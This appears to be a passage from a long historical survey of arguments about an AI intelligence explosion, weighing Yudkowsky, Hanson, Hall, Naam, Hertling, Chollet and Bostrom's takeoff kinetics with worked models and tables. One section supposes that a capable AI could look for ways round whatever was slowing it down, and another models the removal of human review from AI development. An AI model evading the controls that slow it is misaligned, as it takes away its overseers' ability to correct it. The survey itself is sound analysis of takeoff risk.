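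He called this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. Natural selection is an outside source in the sense used above, because smarter hominids did not make it work better. The fossil record therefore gives some evidence of how hard each step was for evolution, but it contains no case of intelligence improving the process that produced it. Engineers may also face different obstacles from evolution's, particularly above the human level, where there is no fossil record.

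The other main argument concerns computer chips. Yudkowsky had asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law kept the same slope past the date when machines would have a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that improving chips might get harder as fast as the machines got smarter. Yudkowsky thought this would be a strange coincidence. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds, and he saw no reason they would still need 18 months to double the power of a chip. He added that if chip design were hard enough to prevent an acceleration, human engineers should have made slower progress than they did.

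The last step is open to doubt, because the human effort did not stay constant. The report notes that the chip maker Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in successive generations of chips, although computing power grew faster than the investment. It also lists contrary evidence, including Yudkowsky's suspicion that exponentially growing investment in science has produced roughly constant progress each year in many fields. He concluded that no single growth law covers every case, and that researchers should model the underlying causes instead of choosing a favourite historical curve.

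He himself expected "bottleneck or breakthrough". Without outside help, a self-improving AI would either get stuck, as all existing ones had, or improve until it took off, with only a narrow band in between. He thought takeoff would require far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. But AI systems get outside help from the entire research community. Under the formula, an AI with a k of 0.9 would get stuck by itself, but with people working on it too, progress would be ten times as fast as people could manage alone. AI could therefore spend many years in the band between getting stuck and taking off.

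### Where the comparison fails

A reactor uses up a negligible part of its fuel in 28 minutes, so the thousandth generation of neutrons is almost as likely to hit uranium as the first. Researchers, however, use up the easier discoveries, so a process that starts well above the threshold can still die out. Suppose k starts at 2 but falls by a tenth with each generation, to 1.8, then 1.62. After seven generations, the number of new improvements per generation would have grown 14-fold instead of 128-fold, and it would then begin to shrink.

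k can also rise as the system improves. A pile needs someone to add a layer or pull out a rod, but an AI that becomes better at research may raise its own k. Yudkowsky noted another difference of this kind. Uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas a capable AI could look for ways round whatever was slowing it down. If each improvement raises k a little, S and k are no longer independent, and more human research would bring forward the date at which AI crosses the threshold, even though the threshold is still at 1. The effect would work in the opposite direction if human research mainly used up easy discoveries that AI could otherwise have made.

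Ideas also differ from one another in ways that neutrons do not. As Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each improvement has to be new. Some ideas, such as Newton's calculus, make many kinds of problems easier, but most do much less. Hanson agreed that insights vary enormously in scope, with many small and a few large. An average k could hide this variation. A field might appear to be far below the threshold for years because nobody has yet had the one idea in a thousand that leads to hundreds of others. If two researchers have the same idea, the second adds nothing, but many people can use one idea at once without using it up.

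These differences make k much harder to measure in research than in a reactor. The settled level of a pile shows how near it is to the threshold, since 1 − k = S/N. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (DOE, 1993) explains that operators often do not know the strength of their source, but can still use the level before a change in k to predict the level after it. Fermi could therefore approach the threshold in small steps and check his calculations at each one. This method works because the source stays constant between readings, but in AI research the outside inputs have kept growing, and there is no agreed unit for counting discoveries.

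## 2008–2014: Humans and machines as a system that already improves itself

Some writers doubted that AI self-improvement would become self-sustaining at a definite moment, as Fermi's chain reaction did. They argued that people and their machines already form a system that improves itself, and that it has long done so without runaway improvement. On this view, an AI that began to help design itself would be joining an existing process, so there would be no special reason to expect a sudden change at that point.

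### The scientific community and the world economy

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether any machine could keep improving itself without limit. He reviewed half a century of learning programs that had improved for a while and then stalled. Individual minds seemed little better. He wrote that chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and that people learn rapidly as children but then settle into a stable understanding of the world. The scientific community was the most convincing example he found of unlimited improvement. A scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but Hall saw no upper limit to what science as a whole could learn.

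Hall also thought that a community was better at escaping its own mistakes. One person can get stuck in a wrong way of thinking, but a community contains people with many different assumptions, some of which turn out to fit the problem. He concluded that self-improvement could continue without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than one that starts from a single human-level machine. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction now looks wrong, since programming became one of the first skilled jobs in which AI was widely useful.

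Tomasik finds another of Hall's arguments among the more convincing ones against a sudden takeoff. An AI that tried to become a world power by improving itself alone would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and equipment. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy whatever else it needed. For example, an AI that needed faster chips could write software to earn the money for them instead of inventing its own way to make them. In the outside-source formula, an AI that works alone gives up S, the improvements it gets from everyone else, so its progress dies out if its k is below 1.

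Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect an economy that includes such AIs to grow smoothly. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that large systems with many interacting parts tend to improve gradually, so the world economy, which contains many of these systems, should improve most gradually of all. The rare bursts of innovation that Hanson counted in the 2008 debate are exceptions to this tendency.

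Trade doesn't limit how fast an AI can grow, either. Suppose an AI business starts at a millionth of the size of the world economy, which grows by 3% a year. If the business doubles every year, it catches up in about 21 years, and if it doubles every month, it catches up in about 20 months. The size of the economy determines how many doublings the AI needs, not how long each one takes. Human firms struggle to keep doubling partly because they have to recruit and train people, whereas an AI business could copy its workers. Tomasik accepts that copying distinguishes an AI from an ambitious person. He adds that the AI's best way to spread might be to become a product that many people want to install, which is a form of trade.

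### People leaving the loop

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that Good was wrong to tie the intelligence explosion to an ultraintelligent machine. He thinks it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and machines together already are one. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler started programming, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory and spent much of his time making programs fit. Software now does most of this work. It also finds errors, runs tests and helps refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does).

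Tyler argues that networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and that both the networks and the machines are getting better. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to object that the designer has not improved because individual people are no more intelligent than they used to be. But each person still thinks at roughly the same speed as before and, as Hall points out, takes years to grow up and about another decade to become an expert. Education can help, though not necessarily at an increasing rate. Hanson, quoted by Tomasik, notes that average IQ scores rose greatly but steadily over the last century.

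These slow human steps matter more as the machines get faster. Suppose that one round of improvement takes nine days of machine work and one day of human review. If the machines become 100 times faster, their work takes only 0.09 days, and the review takes up almost all of the round. Tyler expects no sudden speed-up when people are no longer involved, because by then AI will be writing most of the code and people will only be reviewing it, less often as they gain confidence. The table gives the average length of a round as reviews become less frequent.

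| Human review | Average days per round | Pace compared with reviewing every round |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 1.09 | 1 |
| Every 2nd round | 0.59 | 1.8 times |
| Every 10th round | 0.19 | 5.7 times |
| Every 100th round | 0.10 | 10.9 times |
| Never | 0.09 | 12.1 times |

Ending the last few human reviews makes little difference, as Tyler expects. But the whole withdrawal of reviewers makes progress 12 times as fast, and the speedup would feel sudden if they went from checking every round to checking one in a hundred within a few months. Gradual withdrawal avoids a single jump but doesn't limit the total acceleration.

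Tyler traces the intelligence explosion back to the evolution of brains, and quotes Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every 15 million years after the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago. Moravec compared this with the processing power of robot controllers, which doubled every year or two. Brain size and processing power are different measures, but if the comparison is taken at face value, the doubling time fell by a factor of around ten million within what Tyler regards as one continuous process. If so, knowing that the process has already started gives little reassurance about its future speed.

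### Intel's steady progress

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a 2014 blog post he later revised, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam describes corporations as entities with far more than human intelligence that already work on improving their own intelligence. His example is Intel, which employed tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing them. Those processors then ran the software that helped design the next generation. This feedback helped sustain Moore's law, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

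Naam's example is strong evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades without a sudden acceleration. It is less clear what would happen if software replaced Intel's engineers. Suppose a generation of chips takes 24 months: nine of human design work, nine of computation and six of manufacturing. If each generation doubles the speed of computation, the second takes 19.5 months and the third about 17, but none can take less than 15 because the human work and the manufacturing don't get faster. If software takes over the human work and also doubles in speed each generation, the second generation takes 15 months, the third 10.5, and later ones approach the six months needed for manufacturing.

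Intel's doubling time did not fall even as much as it does in the first case. One possible explanation is Hanson's remark that design tasks got harder as engineers got better tools. Intel also kept adding researchers, so feedback alone was not sustaining the pace. Replacing the people could speed up the loop a lot if the doubling time stayed steady because human work was slow, but might produce only a one-time increase in pace if it stayed steady because growing difficulty used up every gain.

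A company's research can also save too little to fund further improvements. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The firm saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost and cannot use the savings to fund an accelerating series of improvements. However, the result depends on the price of research. If AI could do the same research for $50,000, the firm would recover its money in two months and could afford many improvements that had not been worth making before, at least until the cheap ones ran out.

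### How much harder each redesign gets

Naam also argued that an AI's improvements to itself would shrink with each generation. He compared the problem to simulating molecules, where even the fastest approximate methods need four times as much computation for a system twice the size. If designing minds is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could then design an AI only 19% more intelligent than itself, and the gains from all generations together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

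The essayist Gwern quotes Naam's original version, in which the AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That version was inconsistent, because a less intelligent human team had built the AI, so the AI should have been able to build at least its equal. The revised figures follow from the rule that a designer with intelligence I can build a mind with intelligence 2√I, where the human team's intelligence is 1. The team builds an AI at 2, which builds one at 2.83, then 3.36, and so on towards 4. The next table applies the same reasoning to other assumptions about how fast the work increases.

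| Work needed to design a mind twice as intelligent | Gain from first redesign | Gain from second redesign | Limit compared with the first AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | 26% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 4 times as much | 41% | 19% | 2 times |
| 2.8 times as much | 59% | 36% | 4 times |
| 2.3 times as much | 78% | 62% | 32 times |
| 2.14 times as much | 88% | 77% | 1,024 times |
| Twice as much | 100% | 100% | None |

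Naam writes that there is no takeoff unless the work rises linearly, as in the last row, or almost linearly. But an AI that stopped at 32 times its original intelligence would still have changed enormously. The forecast therefore depends on how steeply the work rises, which nobody has measured for the design of minds, and chemistry gives little reason to prefer one row over another.

The calculation also assumes that each generation has only one AI, which works for as long as the human team did. In the second row, ten copies that did ten times the work would raise the limit tenfold. If the number of copies also grew in proportion to the AI's intelligence, perhaps because better software let the same chips run more of them, each generation would be 41% more intelligent than the last and there would be no limit. This assumes that copies can divide the work perfectly, but Tomasik notes that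 human engineering projects get diminishing returns from extra workers and that some tasks cannot be divided. Copying could still turn Naam's shrinking gains into steady exponential growth, even if minds were no easier to design.

### Improving a less capable system

Tomasik's argument about catching up denies that self-improvement is special, and it also implies that AI should be "exploding" faster now than it will once it has matched its designers and has no superior example to guide it. Tomasik adds that steady human progress could stay ahead of a slow exponential for a long time. For example, if AI starts at a level of 100 and people raise it by 10 points a year, an AI that started at the same level and improved itself by 2% a year would take about 135 years to catch up.

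Chess is a partial counterexample. Programs on ordinary commercial hardware have been able to beat the strongest human players since about 2005, and they kept improving long afterwards. Their programmers did not need to play better chess than the programs, because they could test each change by having two versions play each other. Research has no such simple test of quality, so Tomasik's argument may still apply there. But Tyler expects machines to overtake people in one field at a time. If he is right, progress may get harder in some parts of AI research while people are still helping a weaker system catch up in others.

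The slow exponential also depends on the amount of AI labour. If one AI can improve itself by 2% a year and ten copies can do ten times as much, the rate rises to 20%. The AI then gains 20 points in its first year, while people would add 10.

### Researchers that can be copied

Existing technology has already multiplied one kind of mental work in this way. William Hertling, also a novelist, replied to Naam in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014). He guessed that there were at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, but millions of computers that could run the best chess program. Once one computer could play that well, so could the others. Hertling agreed with Naam that the first human-level AI would be less capable than the tens of thousands of people behind it, but he expected copying to change this. If the first AI needed 10,000 computers, Moore's law would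 reduce the number to 100 after ten years and to one after twenty. The result would be a whole civilisation of AIs, or a smaller number that ran much faster.

Hall had made a similar forecast for a human-level AI that never improved its own software. He assumed faster progress in hardware, so after ten years a machine of the same cost would run the AI 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. The AI could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. His expectation of a slower takeoff therefore applied mainly to the period before a community of capable AIs existed. After that, hardware progress could enlarge the community and speed it up.

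Hertling did not expect AI to become superintelligent within days or weeks, because it would have to test its improvements. In his example, an AI tries 1,000 ideas, each of which needs ten hours of training and two hours of testing. The AI needs all 10,000 computers to run, so it tests the ideas one at a time, which takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. But with the hardware progress Hertling predicts, the same number of computers could run 100 copies of the AI ten years later, and the tests would take five days. Larger AIs would probably need longer training, which would cancel some of this gain.

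80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how feedback works once the researchers are software. If doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of AI algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many effective researchers. Those researchers can then produce the next doubling, and this continues until something else limits it. If the returns are lower, the process slows down. The history of science and of Intel cannot show which would happen, because a better chip or program has never doubled the number of human researchers.

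## 2013–2017: Whether a society counts as one high intelligence

The history of human progress is a good guide to how a superintelligent AI would improve itself only if societies and AIs are intelligent in a similar sense. If a society is much more intelligent than any person, its history shows how at least one such system develops. But that history may be of little use for predicting how a single mind far better than ours would develop if a society is just many ordinary minds.

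### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

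A society's intelligence is collective. A thousand people can read a thousand proofs at once, but reading any one proof still takes as long as the fastest reader needs. Bostrom defined superintelligence relative to the intelligence that exists now, so no present society qualifies. He thought collective intelligence worked best on problems that people can divide into parts and check separately, such as building a space shuttle.

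Whether a million researchers can replace one much better mind therefore depends on the problem. Suppose a problem requires one key idea, which everyone would recognise once somebody had it, and each researcher has the same small, independent chance of having it in a given year. If that chance is one in 100,000, a million researchers will almost certainly find the idea within the year. If it is one in a billion, they have a 0.1% chance, and would need about 700 years for an even chance. A single mind with an even chance of finding the idea within the year would be more likely to do so than all of them together. Real communities can improve their odds by first finding easier ideas that lead towards the hard one, but nobody knows how many of the ideas needed for better AI can be found this way.

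### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars recommended moves, a fifth master provided commentary, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

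Yudkowsky estimated that the 5,000 voters together had about 10^18 synapses (connections between brain cells) and Kasparov about 10^14. The World Team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but it still lost to Kasparov. Yudkowsky inferred that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because people can share their thoughts only by talking and writing. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member.

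Kasparov's game against the World Team is weak evidence for how inefficient groups are. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, where he could see its plans without revealing his own. He added a footnote saying this substantially weakened the evidence. Most of the voters were also too weak at chess to help much, so the result doesn't show how well 5,000 experts would have played together.

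The way the team chose its moves also mattered. After move 50 the position was a draw with best play. At move 54, three of the four official analysts recommended moves that later computer analysis showed would have kept the draw, but the voters chose the losing move recommended by the fourth, Irina Krush. She had won every vote from move 10 to move 50, and her shared file of analysis had done much to coordinate the team. A chess team can play only one move at a time, and one bad move can lose the game. Scientists who lose an argument with their colleagues, however, can often test their idea anyway, and one success may be enough to prove them right.

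Later games had mixed results. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reports that some 143,000 people, again choosing moves by popular vote, held Magnus Carlsen to a draw from a semi-random starting position. Only 700 votes kept the team from giving away a piece on its fifth move, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of around 70,000 a year earlier. The opponents, the coaching and the quality of the voters all differed, so these games cannot show how much stronger a team becomes when it doubles in size.

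Adding people can even make a group perform worse than one of its members would alone. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* cites an experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly played a Pokémon video game and took 394 hours to finish it. A child can finish the same game in about 25 hours.

### Where groups do better than individuals

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives several reasons groups often outperform individuals. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital combines skills that no single doctor has. Group members can correct one another's mistakes, and the average of many guesses is usually more reliable than a single guess because random errors cancel out.

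The review also lists experiments, including one from 1932 in which Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved many more of them. Groups would have some advantage even if their members ignored one another. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four will solve it is 59%. Nobody, alone or in a group, solved the last two problems. On those, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually spotted the mistake. The groups were therefore better at avoiding errors even when they could not find the answer.

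Larger groups do not always perform better. In a 1952 study of games like Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study found that a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. Both studies used small groups and short tasks, so they are weak evidence about thousands of researchers working for decades.

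Large organisations can do things that no individual could, but they also make mistakes that individuals can see. A commenter on the AI Impacts page argued that these mistakes disqualify companies as superintelligences. Even a grandmaster should assume that a surprising move by a modern chess program is a good one, but investors don't assume this about a company's decisions. Its share price often rises when it fires a chief executive whose errors had been obvious for years. Another commenter replied that this kind of superiority is relative, so an institution could be superior in this way to some people and not others.

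AI Impacts also warns that organisations are a limited model for AI. Nobody can copy a person's mind onto new hardware or take it apart and recombine the pieces, so human organisations cover only a small part of the range of possible superintelligences.

The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research sets a lower bar for superintelligence. In a November 2025 talk, described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that it has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can all do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples was kaizen, a Japanese system of continuous improvement. Factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own part of it.

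Weyl was mainly concerned with how engineers should build AI, and argued that separating it from people makes it dangerous and less useful. His use of "superintelligence" also implies that one can exist for millennia without an intelligence explosion. But the institutions he describes all depend on human minds working at human speed, so their history doesn't show that a much faster or cleverer mind would improve as slowly.

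### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the fullest case for treating civilisation as the intelligent system in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, computers and other people. He expected civilisation as a whole to eventually build AI more intelligent than a person, but he thought this AI would be one more part of the system, no more able than a person to design something better than itself. He wrote that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time and that its progress has been roughly linear.

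Jebari and Lundborg's *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Civilisation has gained an enormous amount of techne while human brains have stayed much the same. Chollet expected this pattern to continue after AI arrives, but Yudkowsky expected AI to increase intelligence as well. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

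Chollet denied that intelligence can be general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, whereas the real world has many. In his example of predicting coin tosses, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats every three tosses, which Laplace's rule would miss. Each predictor works in more situations than the one before, and the theorem doesn't rule out one more general than a person. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show how hard such a predictor would be to build.

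Chollet also argued that a mind can develop only together with its body and surroundings, so improving the brain alone achieves little. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience, but saw no reason why it should need decades. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, far surpassed human players after only three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. However, Go is an especially favourable case because the program had the exact rules and could always determine the winner, so it could generate useful experience as fast as its computers could play. AI researchers have to run expensive experiments, and the results are often hard to interpret.

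Chollet asked why people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power if intelligence matters so much. Yudkowsky answered that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences that are possible. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's or 10,000 times as fast. He added that, by Chollet's reasoning, the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzees would show that no human could walk on the Moon.

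The two disagreed most directly about whether brains limit AI research. Chollet wrote that they had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast but had no faster computers, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. If computers became 1,000 times as fast but researchers did not, he expected a speedup of at most five times. He gave no data for either number. Crivello, who also wrote a reply to Chollet, pointed out that AI companies were offering top researchers millions of dollars in pay. This suggests that talent was scarce, but companies also spend heavily on computing, so we can't tell from high pay alone whether talent or computing limits progress more.

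Chollet's claim of linear progress is hard to defend for the economy. Both replies cite the growth of world output, and Crivello adds that output per person has also risen steeply, so population growth cannot explain all of the increase. The claim is more plausible for science. Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy. Both views are impressions, because there is no agreed unit for progress in physics.

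Chollet gave other examples of systems that improve themselves without exploding, such as manufacturing robots that can make better manufacturing robots. He expected other parts of such a system to become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, so the existence of many slow loops doesn't mean a new one will be slow. He added that people look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. But some of these solutions took centuries, and even a temporary bottleneck can slow a takeoff.

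Finally, Chollet argued that if it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, no single AI could build a better one. The MIRI reply again cites Kasparov's game against the World, this time without the caveat about the forum. It also cites Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero as single systems that surpassed everything civilisation had achieved in chess or Go. However, people designed both programs. They show that a machine can outdo a society at a task it was built for, but they don't show whether the same is true of building better machines.

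### Handicaps of a society

Several features of human societies might explain why they improve slowly even though a single system with the same total brainpower would not. Some of these features would also affect a population of AIs.

One is slow communication, which Solomonoff had also noted. Yudkowsky adds that each listener has to reconstruct the speaker's understanding of a problem, and that every new researcher needs years of schooling. Societies reduce this work with textbooks, shared software and tools like Krush's file, but they cannot eliminate it. AIs can avoid the schooling because developers can copy them. But copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and if they report to one another in text, each has to read what the others have written. Ten workers form 45 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million, so a large AI workforce would also need some way to decide who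 has to know what.

Another handicap is that some work must be done in sequence. Suppose a project would take one person 100 years, and ten of those years consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Even if 10,000 people divided the rest perfectly, the project would take just over ten years. Yudkowsky thought an extra decade helped science much more than extra scientists did. Economists have since tested this judgment with data. He considered three explanations: problems get harder as fields add people, discoveries have to build on one another, or human institutions waste talent. He favoured the third, but acknowledged that if either of the others is right, AIs that spread onto more hardware would also gain little from their numbers.

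AIs that thought ten times as fast could finish the same project in about a year if they did not have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky argued that most research is limited by thinking, because most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are exceptions because every minute of their operation is scheduled. By this test, modern AI research looks more like astronomy, since developers try to keep their expensive computers running day and night.

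People in a society also have conflicting aims. Scientists compete for money and status, and funders may support the wrong projects. Yudkowsky wondered why a startup of ten people often seemed about as innovative as a company of 10,000. He suggested that an organisation might have room for only a few "heroes", after which other talented people stop trying, but he did not find this explanation very convincing. But as Hall argued, disagreement can help a community correct its mistakes. Copies of one AI might cooperate more easily than people do, but they might share blind spots and so lose some of the error correction that helped Shaw's groups. AIs at competing companies could have conflicting aims, as people do.

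The handicap AIs seem least likely to share is the lack of access to their own design, a difference Yudkowsky had already stressed in the 2008 debate. A society can improve itself by redesigning its schools, laboratories and laws, but it can't redesign its members' brains. An AI may be able to read every number in its own network, but if it doesn't know which ones to change, it would have to experiment as human researchers do. Human history includes no case of a mind that could redesign itself in this way, which limits what Chollet's examples can show.

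Lastly, a society devotes very little of its effort to AI. Yudkowsky estimated that seven billion human brains together perform about 10^26 operations per second. If 100,000 people each work on AI for 2,000 hours a year, they supply about one part in 300,000 of that. To match humanity's contribution to AI research, an AI would not have to match humanity's total brainpower. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because AI researchers depend on people who make chips, generate electricity and grow food, and more people can move into the field as it becomes more valuable.

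Hanson often asks why AIs would escape a limit that applies to people. Yudkowsky anticipated a question of this kind, whether AIs would also have to spend most of their time earning a living. He answered that an AI could do simple paid work with a small part of its computing power and use the rest for research. But if many AIs competed for such work, they would drive down the price and each would have to do more of it. An AI well ahead of its competitors could devote a larger share of its computing power to research. The choice may also belong to the AI's owners, who have to divide their computers between research and paying customers.

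## 2014–2018: One AI project against the rest of the world

If society devotes little of its effort to AI, it devotes even less to any one AI project. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2014), chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers how quickly a project's AI could improve after reaching roughly human level. His account of takeoff centers on comparing the AI with the human effort that goes into improving it.

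### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom's basic equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. The equation is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, so any history of progress fits it for some value of R. Its predictions come from further assumptions about how O and R change.

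In a box on kinetics, Bostrom divides the effort into three parts:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The work of improving the AI is divided among the AI itself, the project's staff and everyone else. Crossover comes when the AI contributes more than the other two combined.

The world has far more research capacity than almost any single project. The Manhattan Project, which gathered many of the best physicists in one place, was a rare exception. But Bostrom points out that most of that capacity is not aimed at the project's system. Outside work counts only if it "can be appropriated and used by the project", which includes a faster chip that anyone can buy but excludes a rival's secret training method. O(world) may therefore be much smaller than the world's total research capacity, and crossover could come while the AI does only a small fraction of the world's research.

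Bostrom expects AI improvement to go through two phases. At first, people contribute most of the effort to improve the AI, and that effort grows as the project's success attracts money and staff. After a point he calls crossover, the AI contributes most of the effort, so each gain in its ability increases the effort going into the next gain. He also distinguishes the difficulty of reaching human level, which mainly affects when takeoff begins, from the difficulty of going beyond it, which affects how fast takeoff proceeds.

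### Crossover when difficulty is constant

Suppose difficulty stays the same. Let c be everyone else's contribution and let the AI contribute in proportion to its intelligence, so that

dI/dt = c + aI

Bostrom's simplest case has only the second term, which gives exponential growth. Now let I start at 10, with c at 10 points a year and a at 0.05 a year. People begin by adding 10 points a year and the AI adds half a point. The solution is

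I = (10 + c/a)e^(at) − c/a

and crossover comes when aI equals c, which is at I = 200, after about 12.9 years. The table varies the outside effort.

| Outside effort (c) | Level at crossover | Years to crossover | Years to reach 1,000 | Years from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 12.0 | 46 | 44 |
| 10 | 200 | 12.9 | 35 | 43 |
| 20 | 400 | 13.4 | 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 800 | 13.6 | 16 | 36 |

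Doubling the outside effort from 10 to 20 delays crossover by only half a year. As in Solomonoff's equations, the AI's faster progress nearly cancels the higher level it has to reach. With the extra effort, the AI reaches any given level sooner, and it reaches 1,000 ten years earlier. The extra effort matters less later, when the AI does most of the work.

The feedback loop alone does not make a takeoff fast. In this example, the yearly gain has risen from 10.5 points to 20 by crossover, but as a percentage of the AI's level it has fallen from 105% to 10%, and it keeps falling towards 5%. The AI's level would eventually double about every 14 years. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, if the AI could improve its software at electronic speed. That would require a far larger a, since even doubling once a day requires a value of about 250 a year.

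The example also assumes constant outside effort, whereas Bostrom expected it to grow. If it grows by 5% a year from the same start, crossover comes after about 19 years instead of 12.9. If it grows by 12% a year, crossover never comes, because people's contribution always exceeds the AI's. Yet in both cases the AI improves faster than it would with constant outside effort. A late crossover can therefore mean that people are still driving rapid progress.

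### When the difficulty changes

Bostrom's second case assumes that a constant outside effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months, which he took to be roughly in line with the history of hardware and software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, difficulty must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, so R = 1/I. Once the AI contributes too,

dI/dt = (c + I)I

After crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the equation reaches infinity 18 months after crossover. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and expected physical limits to intervene.

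The historical comparison gives it little support, because the effort behind those decades of steady doubling was growing too.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considered the opposite case, in which difficulty rises linearly with intelligence. The AI's effort then grows only as fast as the difficulty, and progress settles at a constant amount per year. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising difficulty, but Bostrom had said that a fast takeoff could happen even if difficulty rose moderately, provided that effort grew quickly enough. However, if effort grows only in proportion to the AI's intelligence, any steady rise in difficulty with intelligence makes growth slower than exponential. The extra effort needed for a fast takeoff would have to come from something else, such as buying hardware to run more copies.

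The assumption about difficulty also changes how outside help affects crossover. The next table uses the same starting level and the same a, and R starts at 1 in all three cases so that they begin at the same pace.

| Difficulty as intelligence rises | Years to crossover, c = 10 | Years to crossover, c = 20 | Progress after crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 2.4 | 1.5 | Infinite within 8 months if c is 10, within 4 if c is 20 |
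| Stays constant | 12.9 | 13.4 | Approaches 5% a year |
| Rises in proportion | 122 | 245 | Approaches half a point a year |

When difficulty falls, doubling outside effort brings crossover forward and halves the remaining time. When difficulty rises, doubling outside effort doubles the wait for crossover, although the AI reaches a level of 200 in 75 years instead of 122. The near-cancellation in the first table therefore depends on constant difficulty, and a larger research community can either delay crossover or bring it forward.

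Bostrom gave several reasons why improving machine intelligence might become easier around human level. One was that the first whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, might require hundreds of scanning machines to make, but improving it would be mainly a software problem. Programmers could easily try changes such as adding neurons to one region, though he expected progress to become harder again after they had tried the most promising changes. Another reason was that AI might lack only one insight, with everything else ready.

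How much a project could gain by buying more hardware depends on how much it already uses. A million dollars could scale up a program that runs on a personal computer by thousands of times, but scaling up one that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more. Today's leading AI systems are closer to the second case, since developers train them on huge clusters of chips.

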